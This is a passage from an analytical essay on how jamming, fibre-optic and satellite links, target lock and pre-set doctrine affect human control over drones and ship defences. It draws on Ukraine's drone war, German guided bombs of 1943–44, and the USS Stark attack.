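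The gain also combines the effects of resisting jamming and helping unskilled pilots. Jajcay's team lost 31% of its sorties to enemy jamming, so even if target lock had saved every one, the team's hit rate would have risen by at most 31 percentage points. CSIS reports an improvement of at least 50 points. Hambling estimates that jamming brings down at least half of FPV drones, which would allow a larger gain from resisting it, but target lock can save only the drones whose operators marked a target in time. If CSIS's figures are right, much of the gain must come from making the drones easier to fly.

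Other details in the CSIS study support this. Flying an FPV drone by hand takes long practice, while people can learn the automatic functions in half an hour to a day. Target lock also removes the effect of video delay in the last seconds, which helps against a moving vehicle even when nobody is jamming. But a force could get these benefits without losing the operator, by giving its pilots automatic steering and keeping the link open so they can call off the attack.

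Armed forces can have good reason to buy the module even if its maker exaggerates the gain. If the module adds 10% to the price of a drone and raises the hit rate only from 40% to 50%, the average cost per hit still falls from the price of 2.5 ordinary drones to that of 2.2. Large orders are weak evidence for a fourfold gain, because a much smaller gain would also justify them.

### Wider use from 2025

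The Institute for the Study of War found that neither side was using AI drones at scale in early June 2025. It didn't count drones that lock onto a target chosen by a person as fully AI-enabled, but it found that both sides had run into difficulties with these drones and had turned to fibre-optic ones instead.

The Ukrainian purchasing figures fit that finding. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it contracted for that year. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* reported a plan to put AI guidance on about half of the drones bought in 2025, and suggested this could make the fleet twelve times as effective. CSIS's hit rates imply a smaller gain. If the half with AI guidance hit 75% of the time and the other half hit 15%, the average is 45%, three times the old rate.

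In Operation Spider's Web in June 2025, Ukraine used trucks to smuggle drones close to Russian air bases, and it claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. According to UNIAN, Ukraine said that when some drones lost their signal, they used AI to continue along a planned route, and their warheads armed automatically when they detected their targets. On this account, software completed attacks on bases that planners had chosen in advance.

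The operation is weak evidence about attacks at the front. A parked aircraft is large, stationary and in the open, which makes it a nearly ideal target for image software. The total of 41 also combines strikes flown by people with any that the software finished, so we can't work out the software's success rate from it.

By late 2025 the same functions were in ordinary use at the front. Mex told Pavlov and Hunder that he had hit what appeared to be a Russian tank from 20 km away, and that he "simply could not" have done so without the extra guidance. Ukraine had by then introduced dozens of such systems, some on thousands of drones, though people in the industry said the software often still needed improvement.

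*Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates the large-scale use of AI guidance to 2025 for FPV drones and 2026 for medium-range fixed-wing drones. From the spring of 2026, the medium-range drones were attacking Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front. Axe argues that AI guidance has largely solved the jamming problem that disillusioned Jajcay.

That is plausible for drones whose operators keep contact until they have found a target, but Axe doesn't separate the effect of the guidance from that of longer range, better links or larger numbers. A researcher quoted in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* was more cautious about the Hornet, one of the drones involved. He said it can fly the last metres by itself, which helps because some Russian vehicles carry jammers, but that it is still unclear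 exactly what AI does in the drone's operation.

In August 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence said more than 70 different AI and computer-vision systems were in use, and that it aimed to equip every front-line drone with such functions. The figure counts types of product, so it doesn't show what share of drones have them. The ministry said a human operator makes the final decision on selecting and attacking a target. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that all the systems then in the field kept a person in the loop to a significant degree.

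### Image navigation and the attacks on Kyiv

Planners can choose a fixed target for Russia's long-range Geran drones, its versions of the Iranian Shahed, before launch, but the drones then have to find it hundreds of kilometres away. Satellite navigation can guide them there until Ukrainian jammers interfere. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president on defence technology, said in September 2026 that some of the jet-powered drones attacking Kyiv had no live control and used satellite navigation. He added that Russia had recently improved their inertial navigation, which estimates position from the drone's own movement (LB.ua, *"Флеш": Частина "Шахедів" не має онлайн-керування*, 2026).

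Russia has since equipped newer models to navigate using stored images of the ground. UA.News' *Russia has equipped the Geran-4 and Geran-5 with electronic warfare-resistant navigation systems* cites Beskrestnov as saying that Russia had already used the method on smaller drones, including the Lancet. The system, called Susanin, doesn't need a radio signal, so jamming can't interfere with it directly.

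Light, season and the length of shadows also affect how well the camera's view matches the stored pictures, and the system works noticeably worse at night. UNN's *How the Russians made their "Gerans" even more dangerous* describes it as a backup that is less accurate than satellite navigation, and notes that Ukraine uses similar systems on its own strike drones. 24tv.ua's *"Герань-5" научилась летать без GPS* says there is no official confirmation of the new Geran-5 version's name or type of image system.

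On 2 December 2026, Russia launched about 30 jet-powered drones at Kyiv in five hours, most of them similar to the Geran-5, according to Ukraine's air force as cited in UNN's *New technologies in Russian drones*. One struck near the National Opera and damaged the German embassy. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* reported at least nine dead and 49 injured that day. Fakti.bg's *New Russian technology poses a serious challenge for Ukraine* reported that the city's mayor later put the number killed on 2 and 3 December at 13.

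Beskrestnov wrote that day that Kyiv had two electronic domes, one against satellite guidance and one against radio control. As a result, he said, Russia was now shelling the city practically "at random", using the drones' autonomous guidance. This is one official's interpretation, and it is unclear what "autonomous guidance" means here.

Without its operator, a drone could finish an attack by navigating to a preset point. Beskrestnov explained that after the last satellite signal, the drone holds its course with a compass, an altimeter and other sensors. A drone that flies its last 50 km one degree off course misses its target by almost 900 m. In a dense city, such strikes could look random even though a planner had chosen every aim point. If the drone also compares the ground with stored pictures, winter changes to the landscape could add to the error.

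The phrase could also mean that the drone looks for something to hit. Фокус's *"Шахеди" стають ракетами* gives a fuller version of Beskrestnov's statement. He said that when jamming hides its target, a Shahed's standard program is to keep searching until the fuel runs out, and that with a different program it attacks anywhere. "Searching" could mean recognising objects on the ground, which would make this area search over a city of millions, or it could mean circling until the signal returns, which is still navigation.

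Beskrestnov was also arguing against Russian officials, who had claimed that Ukrainian jamming was making the drones fall on civilian targets. He replied that an onboard altimeter, which jamming can't disable, sets the drone's height. That answers the claim that jamming brings drones down, but it doesn't rule out that jamming pushes them sideways. His own account, in which two layers of jamming leave the drones to strike almost at random, implies that jamming affects where some of them land. Russia is still responsible for the attacks, because it launches the drones at the city. UNN's summary of his later comments is more careful, and says that specialists need to investigate each crash separately.

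If his reading is right, the two domes deprived Russia of live control of its drones and of its most accurate navigation, but Russia kept launching them. Some drones that jamming sent astray may have missed power stations or military sites, and others may have hit homes instead. Investigators could test the claim by comparing impact points with likely targets and examining the mission software in drones that came down intact.

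## Can a military defeat jamming and keep the operator connected?

A military can often keep the operator connected despite jamming. At ranges of 10 to 25 km, a drone can trail a fibre-optic cable that no jammer affects, and at 150 km it can carry a satellite terminal. Each method has drawbacks, such as a smaller explosive charge, lower speed, a higher price or dependence on a supplier, which is why armed forces buy target lock as well. Still, autonomy is not the only answer to jamming, and it wasn't in the Second World War either.

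### The radio-guided bombs of 1943–44

In the summer of 1943, German bombers began attacking Allied ships with two kinds of radio-guided bomb. The winged, rocket-boosted Hs 293 was meant for unarmoured ships, while the heavier Fritz X could pierce more than five inches of armour. On 9 September, two Fritz X bombs sank the Italian battleship Roma as it sailed to join the Allies, killing 1,393 sailors (Cox, *Fritz X*, 2018). A man in the bomber steered each bomb and had to keep both it and the ship in sight until impact.

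C.I.C. (1945), a US Navy journal, reported that almost 50% of the radio-guided bombs dropped around the Salerno landings hit or did damage by a near miss. The first Allied jammers seemed to improve the sailors' morale but had no effect on the bombs, because they transmitted at around 20 MHz and the bombs' receivers worked between 48 and 50 MHz.

Two American destroyer escorts then sailed with convoys to record the real signals, and by the Anzio landings in January 1944 they had jammers for the right band. But the bomb's receiver could work on any of 18 channels, according to a US ordnance manual transcribed in ww2data's *German Explosive Ordnance* (2019). A bomb usually flew for less than a minute, so the jammer crews trained to find its channel and start jamming within 15 seconds. The bomb's antenna also picked up signals from the bomber above better than signals from the ships below. The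 crews jammed more than a hundred signals off Anzio, but bombs still hit several ships.

Naval Gazing's *German Guided Bombs Part 4* describes how British engineers jammed the bombs without having to search for the German operator's channel. Radio receivers of the period converted whatever they picked up to one fixed internal frequency, in this case 3 MHz. A ship that transmitted at 47 and 50 MHz together created a strong 3 MHz signal inside the receiver, which drowned out the operator's commands on any channel.

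From the spring of 1944, radio-controlled bombs hit no ship in any convoy that had a jammer ship as an escort, according to C.I.C. Of about 20 bombs launched at the beachhead in southern France that August, one hit. Hits also declined because the bombers could not take evasive action while guiding a bomb, and Allied fighters shot down many of them. The Naval Historical Review (1980) lists jamming as one of the defenses at Anzio, along with fighters, smoke screens and heavier anti-aircraft fire.

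The Germans also had the Hs 293 B, which no radio could jam because it took its commands through a wire. The manual says the German air force would have tolerated up to 70% disturbance before changing over, but conditions never became that bad, so the wired version was never used. Monash University's *Henschel Hs 293* suggests instead that Germany did turn to wire guidance once the Allies interfered with the radio. The manual is more convincing because it identifies the version and explains why it went unused.

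A 70% threshold seems very high for a weapon that had almost stopped hitting ships. Perhaps the Germans didn't know how much of the problem was jamming. In September 1943, British fighters shot down the only German aircraft equipped to monitor for jamming, according to Naval Gazing. Cox writes that the Germans quickly took steps against the jammers, but the US Navy never saw the Germans leave the 48–50 MHz band.

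Other German designs also failed to replace the radio. Germany built about 20 Hs 293s with a television camera in the nose but abandoned them because the television was unreliable. Designers also wanted a link the British could not jam for the BV 246, a glide bomb with a range of 210 km. According to the RAF Museum's *Blohm und Voss BV246 Hagelkorn (Hailstone)*, the link gave them the most difficulty. The US Navy did produce an autonomous homing bomb, the radar-guided Bat, but by then few Japanese battleships were left to attack. Throughout the campaign against shipping, Germany's radio-guided bombs had neither wire guidance nor seekers of their own.

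### Fibre-optic cable

Wire guidance has since returned in the form of glass fibre. A fibre-optic drone unreels a cable thinner than a fishing line, which carries commands out and video back as light. Radio jamming can't block either signal, and the picture stays clear until impact. In the attack on the truck, an operator with a cable would have seen a family walk out of the trees and could have steered the drone into a field.

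The cable also overcomes the limit of the radio horizon, so the drone stays connected behind a hill or a row of trees. A Ukrainian commander quoted by 24tv.ua said Russian crews can launch such drones from any terrain without climbing, which makes the crews harder to find.

Russia first used fibre-optic drones at scale in August 2024, after Ukrainian troops crossed into its Kursk region. Those troops depended on one road, which the drones closed, according to Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*. Ukraine lost 25% more vehicles than Russia in that fighting. The article calls this ratio unprecedented, though it covers losses to every kind of weapon. By mid-2025 Ukraine was catching up, and it soon had more than 80 domestic fibre-optic systems approved for use.

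Both armies had hoped for more from machine vision, the image software behind target lock. The head of a Ukrainian drone company blamed weak guidance algorithms for the slow progress in 2024. Russian developers worked on fibre-optic cable and software at the same time, and the Institute for the Study of War thinks they probably wanted an advantage that didn't depend on the software maturing. Fibre was simple, and factories could produce it in quantity. So in 2024 and early 2025, both sides put much of their effort against jamming into a better link between drone and pilot, which kept the pilot in control.

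Nobody has published a reliable share for either army as a whole, and the 70% figure covers only the Ukrainian National Guard. An officer of the Azov brigade told 24tv.ua in May 2026 that the Russians near Dobropillia were using radio-controlled drones more often than fibre-optic ones. He added that fibre-optic drones are hard to count, because his side mostly identifies them after shooting them down or by the cable they leave.

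Fibre sales give a rough check on the scale of fibre-optic drone use. UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement* (2026) cites an estimate by the Chinese investment bank Huatai Securities that drone production could take 146 million km of fibre in 2026, 155% more than in 2025. It also reports plans for at least 3 million FPV drones in Ukraine and 3.5 million in Russia. That works out to about 22 km of fibre per drone, even counting those that use radio and need no fibre. The estimate looks high unless the average spool is very long or the two countries build far more drones than planned.

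Most fibre-optic drones reach 10 to 25 km. In November 2025 Mykhailo Fedorov confirmed that Russia had a 50 km version, but said it was heavy, slow, sensitive to wind and not often used, according to Adevărul's *Rușii au introdus în luptă drone cu fibră optică*. One Ukrainian model reaches about 40 km. The German journalist Julian Röpcke has seen Ukrainian officers claim 65 km for some Russian drones, which would be the longest range yet if the claim is right.

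The drones' useful range is shorter than these maximums. 24tv.ua, citing Bloomberg, reports that they can fly more than 30 km but the warhead loses much of its effect beyond 15 km, presumably because a longer spool leaves less weight for explosive. The Azov officer said they also climb poorly and fly lower and slower than radio-controlled drones, so mobile gun teams can destroy many of them before they arrive. The cable can also snap, and nets stop some drones, although Russian crews often use one drone to tear a hole in the net and send a second through it.

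Price has also become a limit. Fibre rose from about $4 to nearly $30 per kilometre during 2026, partly because of demand from data centres. The founder of the Ukrainian company TAF Industries said the cable for a 30 km drone can now cost nearly $1,000, against about $300 for a Starlink terminal. At $30 per kilometre, even 10 km of fibre costs as much as the terminal. Russia copes better because it buys centrally and in bulk from Chinese suppliers, while Ukraine's manufacturers buy separately through middlemen.

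Fedorov expects efforts to stop cable-guided drones to speed the war's shift to autonomous ones. That is plausible, but the counter-measures so far are mostly nets, guns and attempts to cut the cable, and nets and guns work just as well against autonomous drones.

### Frequency hopping

A cheaper way to protect a radio link is to keep changing its channel. In frequency hopping, the transmitter and receiver switch channels together in a sequence that the enemy doesn't know. A jammer must then either find each new channel before the next switch or spread its power over all of them. The crews off Anzio had 15 seconds to find a signal on a fixed channel, and they could not have kept up by hand with a radio that hops many times a second.

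If a link hops over 100 channels and the jammer covers them all equally, only a hundredth of the jamming power falls on the channel in use at any moment. This lowers the jamming-to-signal ratio by 20 dB. In the earlier example, with the operator 10 km away and a 10 W jammer beside the target, a link that tolerated 20 dB failed about 2.4 km from the target, a minute and a half before impact. With hopping, it would fail about 300 m from the target, 12 seconds before impact.

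Hopping protects commands better than video because commands need little data and fit in narrow channels. Video needs wider channels, so fewer of them fit in the same band. Hopping also doesn't protect against jamming that exploits a flaw common to all channels, such as the internal frequency that the British attacked in 1944. The jammer can also add power, as the Ukrainian company commander had to do when his vehicles went from one module to seven.

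An operator can also choose frequencies the enemy is reluctant to jam. Russian specialists who examined wrecks of the Hornet, an American-made strike drone in Ukrainian service, concluded that its control channel uses the same bands as Russian army radios. Jamming those bands broadly would also block Russian units' own radios, according to Aktuálně.cz's *Pět metrů nad zemí a dvousetkilometrová rychlost*. But a Russian convoy could accept losing its radios for a few seconds to save a fuel truck, so the shared bands are not the decisive advantage the article claims.

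### Relay drones

A relay drone flies between the operator and the attacking drone, carrying a radio repeater that passes on both commands and video. Its height gives it a clear path over trees that block a direct signal, and it puts the transmitter closer to the receiver. In the same example, if a relay with a 1 W transmitter hovers 2 km from the target and the link tolerates jamming 40 dB stronger than the signal, the distance at which the link fails shrinks from 316 m to about 63 m, or two and a half seconds of flight.

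Relaying the signal requires a second aircraft that must stay in the air, avoid interceptors and keep its own link to the operator. Long-range drones can share this work by forming a mesh, a network in which each drone passes signals along for the others, but they then have to stay within radio range of one another.

Late in 2026, Ukrainian drone officers were moving to relays as their main backup and found that they added more complexity, according to an Economist article reported by UNIAN. Michael Kofman, a military analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, was more pessimistic, calling radio and mobile-phone networks expensive, slow to respond and very hard to expand, according to Báo Mới's *Máy bay không người lái Ukraine 'rụng như sung'* (2026).

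### Satellite terminals

A drone with a satellite terminal sends video and receives commands through a satellite, so hills and distance matter much less. Ukraine's medium-range drones use Starlink or its military version, Starshield, to reach targets up to 150 km behind the front. Both services use the same satellites, which belong to Elon Musk's SpaceX.

Russia has used Starlink too. In January 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert on radio technology, reported that specialists had found a terminal on a downed BM-35 drone. Such a link is harder to jam from the ground because it comes from above. UNN's *Russia integrates Starlink terminals into new strike drones to bypass electronic warfare* (2026) says ground jammers cannot interrupt it at all, but Russia's trailer-mounted system can reportedly jam Starlink within a small area. Mail.ru's *На Украине заявили о первой атаке России «Геранями»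 со Starlink* reports that Beskrestnov studied a video of a Geran strike the same month and concluded that software had found the target and a person had then steered the drone to it by Starlink. He inferred the satellite link because there were no other drones nearby that could have formed a mesh. If he was right, even a drone built to fly hundreds of kilometres can have a pilot in its last minutes.

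The supplier of a satellite link is a greater weakness than jamming. In July 2025 a software fault cut off Starlink along the whole front for two and a half hours, and Mediafax's *Pana globală Starlink a afectat comunicațiile militare ale Ucrainei* cites a drone commander as saying that several operations had to be delayed. On the night of 14 October 2026, Ukrainian drones flying faster than about 160 km/h lost their connection, drifted and crashed. One commander told reporters that his unit lost more than $1 million worth of drones and stopped flying for three days. Another commander slowed his drones to 130 km/h, but the link still kept dropping out.

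The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine’s drone warfare vulnerability* (2026) reports that on 24 October Ukraine's defence ministry declared the service restored at speeds above 400 km/h. In early November the 160 km/h limit returned over Russian-occupied territory, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk shifts the blame for throttling Starshield in Ukraine*. Who ordered the limit is still disputed. Musk said he had restricted the commercial Starlink service but denied responsibility for restricting Starshield, and US officials blamed SpaceX.

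The effect on air defence was smaller than some accounts suggested. The Institute for the Study of War calculated that the share of Russian jet-powered drones Ukraine brought down fell from 77% to about 74%, as Cybernews' *Here’s how Starlink disruptions harmed Ukraine’s defenses* (2026) reports. CBS News' *Elon Musk's Starlink and Starshield, and what they mean to Ukraine* had described a larger effect, writing that Ukraine had lost the shield its interceptor drones provided. A change of three points over ten days could be chance, and fighter jets and other defences may have compensated for some of the loss of interceptor drones. Strike drones had no such substitute. CBS found no working alternative to Starlink, since its nearest competitor had fewer than 400 satellites and Starlink had more than 11,000.

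During those ten days, pilots attacking Russian air defences in Crimea lost all video and had to rely on automatic flight. A force that depends on one company's satellites therefore has a reason to buy autonomy even where the enemy is not jamming.

### Antennas for satellite navigation

Some anti-jamming equipment protects only navigation. The elements of a multi-element antenna receive each signal at slightly different moments, depending on its direction. A processor can combine what they receive so that signals from the jammer's direction cancel out while those from the satellites remain. The antenna on the Hs 293 used a cruder version of this idea to protect commands instead of navigation.

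In principle, an array with N elements can cancel up to N − 1 jammers in different directions. Mukhina (2026) reported in *Russia is working to modernize its weapons on every front* that Russia was expected to fit 20-element antennas to its drones that month, which would in theory require Ukraine to surround each drone with at least 20 jammers. Arrays usually perform worse in practice, because jammers that are very strong or close together are harder to cancel.

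An antenna that protects satellite navigation from jamming takes up space and needs its own electronics, so it suits a Geran better than a small FPV drone, which often has no satellite receiver to protect. The antenna also doesn't give an operator live control. A drone with an accurate position fix can reach the point a planner chose and stay inside its permitted zone, but if an ambulance has parked at that point, no one can stop the attack.

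### The Hornet's link and lock

The Hornet, made by former Google chief Eric Schmidt's company Perennial Autonomy, combines a control link with target lock. It costs about €5,000, weighs 15 kg, carries up to 5 kg of explosive and has hit vehicles 160 km behind the front.

A Starlink terminal keeps the operator connected to the drone on the way, so a person can look at the road and choose a truck. The link is most vulnerable during the attack, when a steep dive can break it even without jamming. Target lock then guides the drone through the rest of its approach. According to UNIAN, Dmytro Zhluktenko, the Ukrainian regiment's analyst, told Business Insider that having the drone do the rest by itself was "just great".

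According to the Russian study of the wrecks, the Hornet locks on from about half a kilometre and strikes at about 200 km/h. It covers that distance in about nine seconds, so if the link fails at the start of the dive, the operator loses nine seconds of live control after a flight of most of an hour. That speed is also above the limit that returned in November, so over occupied territory the speed of the dive alone could now cut the connection.

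Crews can keep the link longer by attacking at a shallower angle. Vladimir Solovyov, a Russian state television presenter, said on Vesti.ru that Hornets glide toward their targets to avoid losing Starlink during the attack. A drone can carry both a Starlink antenna and artificial intelligence, so the antenna doesn't prove, as he claimed, that Hornets have no AI. But the manoeuvre he described makes sense for a pilot who wants to see the target for as long as possible. It also gives gunners on the ground more time to shoot.

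### When keeping the link is practical

Within about 15 km, a cable gives one pilot full control of one drone, and the Russian and Ukrainian armies have both bought such drones in large numbers. Farther out, the operator stays connected only if a relay survives or a satellite company allows the use of its network. Without either link, planners have to choose a fixed target before launch, as Russia does for many of the jet-powered drones it sends to Kyiv.

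Fast manoeuvres make a link harder to maintain. A diving drone loses its satellite link, and a hard turn can break a cable. With a video delay of even half a second, a Hornet at full speed is almost 30 m ahead of where the operator sees it. These problems usually arise after the operator has chosen the target, so target lock can then guide the drone without taking that choice from her.

A better radio doesn't give one operator more time to manage many drones. HuffPost reports that Ukraine, which has fewer soldiers than Russia, wants each soldier to handle more drones. If ten drones reach their targets within the same minute and the operator needs 15 seconds to study each picture and decide, she needs two and a half minutes for all ten. Even if every link worked perfectly, six drones would still be waiting at the end of that minute.

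## How much time does a missile salvo leave for a human decision?

A warship that first detects a low-flying missile at the radar horizon has about 90 seconds before impact if the missile flies just below the speed of sound, and about half a minute if it flies at two and a half times the speed of sound. In that time, one person can approve shots at a handful of the slower missiles, but not at even one of the faster ones. Jamming can't cut a crew off from its own ship's guns, so time is the only constraint here. Navies therefore have officers decide in advance what kinds of object the ship's defences may shoot at.

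### The time budget of a ship under attack

A radar can't see a missile that is still behind the curve of the Earth. The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downward, so a radar sees a little farther than the eye does, to a distance of about

d = 4.12 × (√h1 + √h2)

Here d is in kilometres, and h1 and h2 are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. A radar 20 m above the water can detect a missile flying at 5 m from 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 27.6 km away. The missile covers that distance in 90 seconds at Mach 0.9, roughly 306 metres per second, and in 32 seconds at Mach 2.5.

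Only part of this time is available for decisions. If the crew and its sensors need 10 seconds to detect and classify the missile, and the last useful interceptor must leave the ship 20 seconds before impact, 60 seconds remain for decisions about the slow missile and 2 for the fast one. An officer who takes 10 seconds to approve each shot could approve shots at six slow missiles, but would not have time to approve one at a fast missile.

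All of these inputs are illustrative. *Integrated Ship Defense* (Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey, 2001), written by the engineers who designed the US Navy's Ship Self-Defense System, uses harsher ones. It puts the horizon at about 10 nautical miles and the missile's speed at half a nautical mile per second, which gives 20 seconds from horizon to impact. It allows 15 seconds for a typical manual decision, after which the missile would be 4.6 km away and five seconds from the ship.

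The next table uses the first example's assumptions but changes the radar's height, the source of the warning or the kind of threat.

| Threat | First seen by | Distance | Time to impact | Left for decisions | Shots one person can approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mach 0.9 missile | Ship's radar at 20 m | 27.6 km | 90 s | 60 s | 6 |
| Mach 2.5 missile | Ship's radar at 20 m | 27.6 km | 32 s | 2 s | 0 |
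| Mach 0.9 missile | Ship's radar at 40 m | 35.3 km | 115 s | 85 s | 8 |
| Mach 2.5 missile | Ship's radar at 40 m | 35.3 km | 41 s | 11 s | 1 |
| Mach 0.9 missile | Aircraft, at launch | 100 km | 327 s | 297 s | 29 |
| Mach 2.5 missile | Aircraft, at launch | 100 km | 118 s | 88 s | 8 |
| Drone at 50 m/s, flying at 100 m | Ship's radar at 20 m | 59.6 km | 1,192 s | 1,162 s | 116 |

A taller mast helps only a little, because the radar horizon grows with the square root of the height. An aircraft helps much more. At 3,000 m, its radar horizon for the same missile is about 235 km, so it could in principle track a missile from a launcher 100 km away throughout its flight and warn the ship. These distances are upper limits, and a ship may well detect a small drone much later than the horizon allows.

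### Larger salvos and second shots

If eight slow missiles arrive together, the officer needs 80 seconds but has only 60, so two get through without anyone having approved a shot at them. A second officer could take half of the missiles, or the first could approve shots at the whole group, for example at everything approaching from the north-west faster than 500 knots. That single decision takes about as long for eighty missiles as for eight. A slow salvo therefore leaves time for a person to approve shots at the whole group, even when there is too little time to consider each missile. A fast salvo leaves 2 seconds, which is too short even for a group decision, so a person has to decide before the missiles appear.

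Waiting for approval also costs the ship second and third shots. In the equations that Prengaman and colleagues use, each shot stops its missile with probability p. If the ship can fire M times at each missile and the shots are independent, the chance of stopping all N missiles is

(1 − (1 − p)^M)^N

If each shot has an 80% chance of hitting, firing once at each of six missiles stops the whole salvo only 26% of the time. Two shots at each raise that to 78%, and three to 95%. In the first example, the officer approves firing at the sixth missile just as the last useful interceptor has to launch, so the ship gets only one shot at it. She can approve firing at six missiles at most, and a ship that relied on her approval would be in serious danger from salvos well below that size.

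The real figures are probably worse, because shots are not fully independent. A missile whose jammer fools one interceptor may fool the next one of the same type. The designers want a ship to have about three chances to stop each missile, using different kinds of weapons and sensors.

### What the crew sets beforehand

The Ship Self-Defense System protects American aircraft carriers and large amphibious ships. Officers on board write "doctrine statements", each listing the conditions for firing within one sector around the ship. One example, published by Prengaman and colleagues, authorises firing two short-range interceptor missiles at any unidentified airborne object that radar detects moving at 500 knots or more. It also lets the ship's gun fire automatically, but sets the decoys to semi-automatic, so a person has to order their launch.

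The software then works out whether each radar contact is real. It scores a contact by the logarithm of the average number of hours between false contacts of that quality. A first detection of a kind that is false once in 24 hours scores 1.38, and a score of 3 would mean one false contact in a thousand hours. Each further detection raises the score and each miss lowers it. The system fires when the score passes the threshold and the contact meets the other conditions. An officer who expects a hard fight can choose a "sensitive" response, which makes the system fire sooner on weaker evidence.

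Choosing these few settings takes a good deal of judgment. A cruising airliner with a tailwind can exceed 500 knots over the ground, so speed alone would not rule it out. Limits on height, or on how close the object will pass to the ship, could rule it out, but the published example leaves both blank. Whoever fills them in needs to know what else will be flying nearby at the time.

The Navy also decides in advance how often the system may be wrong. If it allows a false recommendation to the crew once in x hours (the value of x is secret), it allows false automatic gunfire once in 10x hours and a false automatic missile launch once in 100x hours. However, a quick-reaction mode appears to allow automatic fire at the looser limit for recommendations. Software is also less accurate when it has less time, because it has fewer observations of the target.

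Engineers can run the system for days at a test site on land, without firing anything, and count how often it would have engaged a false target. For the most dangerous trials, against supersonic targets, the Navy used an uncrewed, remotely controlled ship, which the system defended in fully automatic mode.

### Who can stop an automatic engagement

On a ship with this system, the officers watch the settings and the state of the weapons during a fight and can change them. In *An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development*, Whitely (2001) illustrates this with an invented night battle that lasts less than five minutes. The officers enter their settings earlier in the evening, order the first shots themselves when the attack comes, and leave the last ones to the automatic mode.

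Officially, these officers are on the loop and can veto the system's decisions, but in the last twenty seconds they have practically no control unless they changed the settings a minute earlier. Prengaman and colleagues concede that a wrong automatic decision leaves "little or no time for intervention", and the interceptor missile steers itself after launch.

Other defences divide the work in similar ways:

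- Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, is a ship's last layer of defence. In automatic mode it finds, tracks and shoots at incoming objects without an order. In manual mode it tracks them and sounds an alarm, but a person has to fire. The crew's main decision is when to change modes, and changing back is also the way to stop it.
- Aegis is the combat system of American cruisers and destroyers. Operators choose the weapon and computers calculate when to fire and where the interceptor will meet its target, according to Watermolen (2025), in *The shield of the fleet*, an official Navy article. Crews can also enter rules that let Aegis fire automatically, and can order it to hold fire.
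- Patriot, which defends bases and cities against aircraft and missiles, has a mode in which the crew orders each launch and another in which the system launches unless the crew stops it.
- Israel's Iron Dome predicts where each rocket will land and ignores those heading for open ground. The main decision its crew makes beforehand is which areas to protect. Operators supervise the launches and can hold one back, but a rocket fired from a few kilometres away gives them very little time to do it.

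In each case the crew decides about a class of threats. An officer who authorises fire at unidentified objects moving faster than 500 knots has decided about every such object that comes near the ship that night, including ones she did not foresee. Air defences in automatic modes have shot down friendly aircraft, and a crew working with a highly automated system has shot down an airliner.

Staff ashore can help the officer revise her decision between fights, when a crew with hours to prepare can set much better rules than it could during an attack. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, then deputy head of US Central Command, told a conference that on at least three occasions, headquarters had used live data from a ship to help adjust its radar and tactics six to nine hours before it went into danger (Defense One, 2025). *War on Iran gives U.S. Navy real-time view of combat system performance* (Taylor,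 2026) reports that the Navy was also sending software improvements to ships already at sea during its 2026 war with Iran.

### USS Stark

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage jet fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, killing 37 sailors. The ship did not fire or launch a decoy. Its Phalanx gun was in stand-by throughout, according to the Navy's investigation, which the Department of the Navy (2018) released in redacted form. The gun's operator had left for the toilet about twenty minutes earlier.

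The captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters that he normally kept the gun in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. His fear was reasonable, since Iraqi aircraft flew over American warships every day, according to an analysis of the attack by the U.S. Naval Institute, and Iraq was practically an ally. But even in manual, the gun should have sounded an alarm, according to anonymous officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*. It probably didn't because it was in stand-by, as the investigation found.

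The attack has become a standard argument for automatic defences. Whitely takes it as proof that ships need an instant response even in peacetime. The timeline is less clear, because Stark's crew had far longer than 90 seconds:

| Before the first hit | Event |
|---|---|
| About an hour | The crew learns of an Iraqi aircraft, then some 200 nautical miles away |
| 11 minutes | The ship's radar picks it up at 70 miles |
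| 6 minutes | A radar operator asks to send a warning; the officer in charge answers, "No, wait" |
| 4 minutes | The aircraft turns toward the ship at 32.5 nautical miles, and nobody notices |
| 2 minutes | The pilot fires the first missile from 22.5 nautical miles |
| 1 minute | The crew radios its first warning; the pilot fires again |

The officer in charge believed the aircraft would fly past. When he realised his mistake, he had about two minutes left, the gun's operator was missing, and nobody was at the weapons console. By then the crew was short of time because it had let ten minutes pass in which it could have acted.

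Three days earlier, another American ship, the destroyer USS Coontz, had made better use of a similar amount of time when an Iraqi Mirage approached. At 39 miles the crew challenged the aircraft by radio, turned the ship so that its weapons could bear, put a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys. The aircraft never turned toward the ship. Its pilot may not have meant to attack, so this is weak evidence that the preparations deterred him, but they show what a crew could do in the time available.

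An automatic gun might have made up for the mistake on Stark. The Naval Institute thinks the ship's Phalanx gun could have stopped both missiles if the crew had put it in automatic mode and turned the ship. Turning mattered because the missiles came in near the edge of the arc the gun could cover. The gun also had an intermittent fault, and the crew hadn't fired it for almost two months. So even the automatic mode would have depended on people to keep the gun working, accept the risk to friendly aircraft, and switch the mode on before the danger was obvious.

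### The Red Sea since 2023

Late in 2023 the Houthis, who control much of Yemen, began attacking ships in the Red Sea with drones, cruise missiles and anti-ship ballistic missiles. Nobody had used ballistic missiles against ships in combat before. They travel at about Mach 5, but they come down from high altitude, so a radar can detect them from much farther away than it can detect a missile that skims the waves.

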